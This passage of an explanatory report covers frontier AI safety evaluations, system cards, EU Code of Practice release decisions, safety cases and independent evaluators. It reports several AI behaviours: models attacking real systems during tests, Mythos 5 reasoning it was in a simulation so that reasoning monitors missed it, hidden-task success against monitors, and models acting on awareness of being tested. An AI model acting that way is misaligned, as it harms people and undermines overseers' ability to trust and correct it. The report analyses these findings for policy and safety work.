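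The technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026) covers newly released models in five areas, including cyber offence, strategic deception and self-replication. In its persuasion tests, one language model tries to persuade another, so even this independent work measures effects on people only indirectly.

Outside tests of this kind usually come after release, so they can warn users but cannot inform the developer's decision to release.

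### What has changed since 2023

In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues surveyed existing evaluations of the social and ethical risks of generative AI. They found that most evaluations covered text and far fewer covered images, audio or video. Most also examined the model alone, rather than people using it or its effects on society. Some kinds of harm had hardly any evaluations. The survey included academic work as well as developers' own tests, so it is only a rough baseline for the table above.

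Developers have narrowed the gap between text and other modalities most for propensity. OpenAI now publishes refusal results for spoken requests, requests that contain pictures, and generated images. Evaluators still have far fewer tests of dangerous capability outside text. One exception is a virology test with images, which the Future of Life Institute lists among the evaluations of Claude 4 Opus in 2025.

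Developers now study more than the model alone, but mainly its tools and safeguards. The 2026 cards include tests of agents that browse, write code and exchange messages. These tests reveal misconduct that a chatbot would have no opportunity to commit.

Effects on people remain the largest gap in developers' published evaluations. Most trials that measured persuasion, loneliness and laboratory skill with comparison groups appeared as separate research papers, often on models that developers had already replaced. System cards often rely on simulated people instead.

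### Reviews by outsiders

Reviewers of system cards use different criteria, so a developer can do well in one review and badly in another. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 review recorded how much detail each company gave, whether it compared its results with human or AI baselines, and how many evaluations it reported. In biology and chemistry, Anthropic's account of Claude 4 Opus was highly detailed and included more than ten evaluations, including an uplift trial on acquiring biological weapons and red-teaming by the consultancy Deloitte. Google's account of Gemini 2.5 Pro was moderately detailed.

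This method rewards disclosure, so a long list of weak tests could look better than one good trial. In the institute's broader safety index of July 2026, no developer scored above a C+ for risk assessment, not even those with the most detailed cards.

A review can instead check whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* covers eight documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, from the GPT-4 card to Meta's report on its Muse Spark model. It assesses whether an outside reader can follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards, and finally to the remaining risk. If a step is missing, the reader has to trust the company's judgement, however candid and detailed the rest of the document is.

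Mowshowitz found such a missing step in Anthropic's 5.2 card. He agreed that the model's biology results fell short of the company's second threshold, but wanted to know what result would have crossed it. Without that figure, outsiders can see a score rise from one model to the next but can't tell how close it is to triggering new safeguards.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes a similar complaint about a different test. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during its behavioural audit. In 43% of transcripts, the model scored at least 6 out of 10 for treating the situation as a test and letting that shape a choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, the card offers little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A reader who knows only the 43% cannot tell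 how far to discount the audit's other results.

### Untested or unpublished

A result missing from a system card can mean that nobody ran the test, that the developer kept the result private, or that the result was published elsewhere. For example, OpenAI reported Astra's score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, in its launch announcement.

Developers sometimes say that they did not run a test and explain why, as OpenAI did about testing GPT-Live for AI self-improvement. Outsiders can then dispute the reason, which they can't do when a card omits the subject.

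Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 before publishing its test results. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on April 2 that Google had tested the model before release and that a model card was "forthcoming". A week later, Google had not published one, although it had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. It later published a card, but until then people using the model could not check what the tests had found.

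Published evaluations can also be incomplete. OpenAI described the red-teaming of GPT-Live without giving success rates, and Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 is redacted.

Developers usually cite security or commercial secrecy to justify withholding information. In its GPT-4 technical report of March 2023, for example, OpenAI cited safety and competition as reasons for not disclosing the model's size or training method. The summaries that the Code of Practice asks signatories to publish may likewise omit anything that would undermine safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, but the regulator receives fuller reports.

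Security is a better reason to withhold some evaluation details than others. A working jailbreak or a corrected laboratory protocol could help an attacker directly, so developers have good reason to keep these private. The number of attempts and the success rate are much less useful to an attacker, although a high rate might encourage more people to try. Commercial secrecy can justify hiding plans for an unreleased product, but it is a poor reason to hide how often a product already on sale helps with fraud.

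Developers also have a practical reason to keep test questions private, because later models might learn the answers from published copies, but they can still publish the results. The developer of the voice model could disclose that red-teamers made 400 attempts to imitate a relative, how many fooled a listener who knew the person, and which safeguards were on, without releasing any recordings or prompts.

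## How do the results lead to a release decision?

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to use test results to estimate how much harm the model is likely to do, then judge whether that is acceptable. The Code of Practice sets out the steps for doing this. It leaves most of the judgements to the provider, which has to justify them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

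### From scores to a decision

For each systemic risk, the provider works through five steps:

1. **Scenario:** It describes how the harm could come about. For example, a gang copies voices from social media clips and rings thousands of grandparents a day.
2. **Model of the risk:** It traces the path from the model to the harm, using the test results and what it knows about criminals, banks and victims.
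3. **Estimate:** It estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate", a cell in a table of probability and impact, or a full probability distribution.
4. **Acceptance:** It compares the risk with criteria it has set, leaving a safety margin.
5. **Decision:** It goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, it has to restrict, withhold or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again.

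The estimate is often the weakest step. The earlier calculation for the voice model gave 1,000 victims a month, but the true number could have been from 31 to 32,000. If each victim loses €5,000, the monthly loss is €5 million, with a range of about €160,000 to €160 million. A provider could call this risk "moderate" and comply with the Code, but a reader would learn more from the range.

The usual acceptance criteria are risk tiers, which are levels of risk that the provider defines. Tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. They are compulsory for the four risks that every provider must assess. Harmful manipulation is one of these, so a provider that treats telephone fraud as harmful manipulation needs tiers for it. For other risks, a provider may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

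Suppose a tier begins when the voice model can fool 30% of relatives in a live call, and testers measure 22%. With the previous model, users later found prompts that raised the success rate by half. The same improvement would raise the new model's rate to 33%, so the provider should treat it as having reached the tier. The Code's safety margin is meant to cover this kind of underestimate, along with later gains in capability and safeguards that people get around.

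The provider then explains its decision in a report to the AI Office, including the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. The report is due by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the provider has submitted an interim version and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. The Code has no approval step, so the provider decides whether to release the model.

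### Why tiers start from capability

Providers must define tiers in terms of capabilities and may add propensities, risk estimates or other measures. Capabilities are required partly because the AI Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and partly because the voice model's refusals do not protect against a thief who can train them away.

However, ranking models by capability alone can be misleading when the danger comes from their own conduct. Mythos 5.1 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos 5. But when Anthropic recreated one of the incidents in which its models had attacked real systems, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Mythos 5.1. Tiers based only on hacking skill would class Mythos 5.1 as at least as dangerous as Mythos 5. Providers therefore have good reason to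 include propensity when they assess the risk of loss of control.

### Two arguments for release

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. A developer can argue that its model cannot cause such harm, or that it can but its propensities and safeguards make the harm unlikely. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out what each argument needs.

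To argue that a model is unable to cause a harm, a developer has a red team list the ways that users or the model could cause it and design stand-in tasks that any such attempt would require. The model must fail these tasks even after fine-tuning. The developer must also show that fine-tuning brings out what the model can do, that the model will remain unable to cause the harm for as long as it is in use, and that the red team is about as good as real attackers at finding ways to cause it. The last point is hard to prove because attackers have more time and may build better software around the model.

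Clymer and colleagues divide the second argument into two. A control argument is that restrictions such as filters and monitors would stop the harm even if users and the model did their best to cause it. A trustworthiness argument is that the model behaves well even though it could do harm. The trustworthiness argument requires reliable tests in a wide variety of situations, and reasons to expect the same behaviour after release. It could fail if the model meets rare inputs that no test included, or if users try harder than the testers did to make it misbehave.

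Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old voice model fools a relative in only 0.1% of calls when it does its best. Even if every safeguard failed, the success rate would still be 0.1%. A new model succeeds almost every time it tries. To keep the rate at 0.1%, the developer might rely on refusals that fail for 5% of fraudulent requests and a filter that misses 2% of them:

1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001

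This calculation assumes that the two safeguards fail independently. If the cover stories that get past the filter also work on the model, 2% of requests succeed, which is 20 times the calculated rate.

Anthropic found an example of such an overlap. During one of the incidents, Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and found that they would have missed the incident, because the same reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Separate monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour.

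### Why inability is a shrinking defence

Anthropic's September 2026 system card uses both arguments for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1, the lower of two thresholds, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training produce known kinds of weapon. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. The company could not say with full confidence whether the model crossed CB-1, so it treated the model as if it had. Its argument for release at this level relies on filters, vetted access, rewards for finding jailbreaks and protection against theft.

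For the higher threshold, CB-2, Anthropic argues that the model is unable to replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. Experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to a world-leading specialist's, and nobody gave it a 4. The biologists' median was 2. The model produced few new ideas and made mistakes that only knowledgeable users tended to catch. But Anthropic notes that some of these weaknesses may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version tested, so the ordinary model might be more capable than the ratings suggest. As a precaution, Anthropic also restricted access to some advanced biology.

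The inability argument weakens as models improve and begin to pass the stand-in tasks. Developers then need harder tests or must rely more on opinion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines Anthropic's February 2026 argument that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace entry-level researchers. Most of the relevant tests were saturated, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's earlier trial with programmers had shown that people can badly misjudge AI's effect on their work.

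Anthropic has since built a harder test, in which a model diagnoses real problems from the company's past. The company expects a model that could replace its research staff to score at least 85%. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives scores of 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for a stronger internal model. A stated threshold lets outsiders see how close models are to it, and on these figures it may not take many more models to reach it.

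Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on inability, then on control and then on trustworthiness. If a model can't help with a weapon, a failed filter doesn't change that, but once a model can help, its safeguards have to work continuously. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists about the company's report of that name, describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers that the company had not noticed. After finding the gap, Anthropic revised a past rating of chemical and biological risk for the worse.

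### How an alignment rating moved from very low to low

Anthropic also rates the risk that misalignment in its models leads to catastrophe. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* rated this risk "very low but not negligible" for Opus 4.6. In April, Anthropic rated the risk for Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". It raised the rating to "low" in August and kept it there when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September.

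In February, Anthropic made an argument about both the model's propensities and its capabilities. It argued that its training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, that its tests had found none, and that the model was unable to undermine those tests. The last claim supports the test results, because good behaviour in a test is less reassuring if the model could have faked it.

The results for Mythos 5.1 made the third claim harder to support. In LinuxArena, which tests whether a model can complete a hidden task without a monitor noticing, it did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic said its monitoring had also improved. Against the newer monitor, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time without extended reasoning and 13.9% with it. Mythos Preview had succeeded 15% of the time in both settings against the monitor in use when it was released. Anthropic concluded that Mythos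 5.1 was not significantly more capable of undermining its oversight. That may be right, but the argument now depends on the quality of the monitor as well as the limits of the model, which makes it partly a control argument.

These results did not change the rating. Anthropic had already raised it in August because of the incidents in cybersecurity tests, even though it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower one. This was reasonable because the company's pre-release audits had not detected misalignment this severe, so later audits that find nothing deserve less trust. The safety margin in the Code also accounts for the accuracy of earlier assessments.

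However, "very low" and "low" are not probabilities, so outsiders can't tell from the change in wording whether Anthropic thinks the risk rose by 10% or tenfold, or how much further it could rise before the company would hold back a model.

### Breadth, depth and 20 business days

With limited time, testers can cover many risks and situations briefly or study a few thoroughly. Arguing that a model can't cause a harm depends more on depth. If every route to the harm passes through one difficult step, convincing evidence that the model can't do that step may be enough. Breadth matters more when the argument is that the model won't cause the harm, because one kind of situation that nobody tried can undermine it. Anthropic ran thousands of audit sessions per model, but before the incidents it had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and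 had no solution within its scope.

A sensible compromise is to test broadly first and then concentrate on results that are close to a tier or hard to explain. Similarly, under the Code, lighter tests during development can trigger a fuller assessment, and the more a release decision relies on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the provider must test it. If the voice model is safe only because of a filter, a few dozen attempts to bypass the filter are not enough.

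The Code gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations, including designing, debugging, running and analysing the tests. Because this is an example and not a minimum, a shorter period isn't automatically a breach, but the provider should be able to explain it. Outside evaluators are also supposed to get adequate time. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days, and Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra. METR called its assessment preliminary. It ran only three tasks or benchmarks itself and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and on what it knew about earlier models.

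Even 20 days would be too short to run a study like the eight-week trial of novices in a biology laboratory. A developer that wants such evidence before release has to start the study on an earlier version of the model or use results from a similar model.

### Models that are exempt from some of the work

Providers can skip some requirements for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a "safe reference model". The reference must have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have gone through the full assessment. The provider must also know enough about it and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

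- The provider foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that add no material risk.
- No known difference in design, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards is likely to increase the risk materially.

If a model qualifies, its provider doesn't have to use outside evaluators before release, give them free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its report. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

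The exemption avoids repeating expensive tests for a slightly cheaper version of the same model. It shouldn't cover a voice model that is connected to a telephone line, even if its benchmark scores stay the same, because the new affordance could greatly increase the number of victims. The exemption is weakest for reference models from before July 2025, because they need not have been assessed under the Code.

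### Who decides when testing is enough?

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that developers still choose what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. Developers may disclose these choices, but the Code does not require them to identify them as value judgements. For example, OpenAI counted Astra's refusals as correct answers on a biology test. Lena considers this defensible, but it reflects a preference for overestimating danger rather than missing it. She also cites OpenAI's decision to release Astra although its reasoning had become harder to monitor, treating the model's alignment as the main safeguard.

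A free choice of stopping point can also distort the results. Suppose a model is slightly above a tier, but chance gives each test a one-in-three probability of placing it below. A developer that may run up to three independent tests and stop at the first favourable one has a 70% chance of getting the answer it wants:

1 − (2/3)³ = 0.70

The Code offers some protection, because providers must give the AI Office all relevant results and at least five random samples from each evaluation. They must also finalise their acceptance criteria at least two weeks before release. But most of the tests may be finished by then, so a provider could still adjust the criteria to fit the results.

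There is also a good case for flexibility. Under the Code, scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, developers may use less advanced methods if these can conclusively rule a risk out, and smaller companies have simpler ways to comply. Anthropic sometimes omits uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. Fixed tests also become outdated quickly. If a law had required ExploitBench, developers would still have to run it even though Astra has saturated it.

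These are strong reasons to let developers choose their methods, but weaker reasons to let them choose the pass mark after seeing the score. A developer could record its criteria, number of attempts and stopping rule before testing, and explain any later change. Martino Lena doesn't want regulators to fix the standards either. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where developers make value judgements, so that each developer has to disclose what it chose and why.

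### Outside evaluators

The Code also requires independent evaluators to test the model, unless the model qualifies for the exemption or the provider can't find suitable evaluators despite an early search. If the provider can't find any, it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Evaluators must have expertise in the risk and in testing models, protect confidential information, and be independent of the provider in finances, operations and management.

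*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that developers can strongly influence when outside assessments happen, what they cover and what gets published. It proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so the paper recommends the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. That level involves more access to private information and an assessment of the company as a whole.

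The AI Office is working out who qualifies as an independent external evaluator. In July 2026, it presented a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence to experts from 19 organisations, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

Two developers went further in late 2026 by letting evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff had access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its evaluators. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

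Embedded evaluators could help with the problem of stopping points, because they may see tests that the company abandoned and objections that it overruled. But they are there only because the company agreed to it, and it might have refused. Martino Lena points out that Anthropic withheld pre-release access to Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute only days before committing to embedded evaluators.

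The AI Office plans an online workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks what access evaluators should have and for how long, who might grade them, and on what grounds a company could redact or delay their findings. It also asks whether reports should indicate what the company removed and whether the removal affects the conclusions. Indicating the effect on the conclusions would be especially useful, because readers otherwise can't tell whether the missing passage matters.

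### The Commission's powers

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, request corrective measures and fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Following the Code doesn't conclusively prove compliance, so the Commission can still challenge a signatory's reasoning.

The first cases concern the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the AI Office had asked both companies for information. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of that report, the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The Office's questions covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

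*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or January. As of December 6, the Commission had confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies may have a legal defence, because the Act exempts research and both sets of incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but some legal experts doubt that the law covers this. The same question would arise for the voice model's developer if a faulty connection let the model ring real pensioners during a test. A broad reading of the exemption could leave the Commission unable to act under these rules, even though the pensioners who lost money had never agreed to take part.
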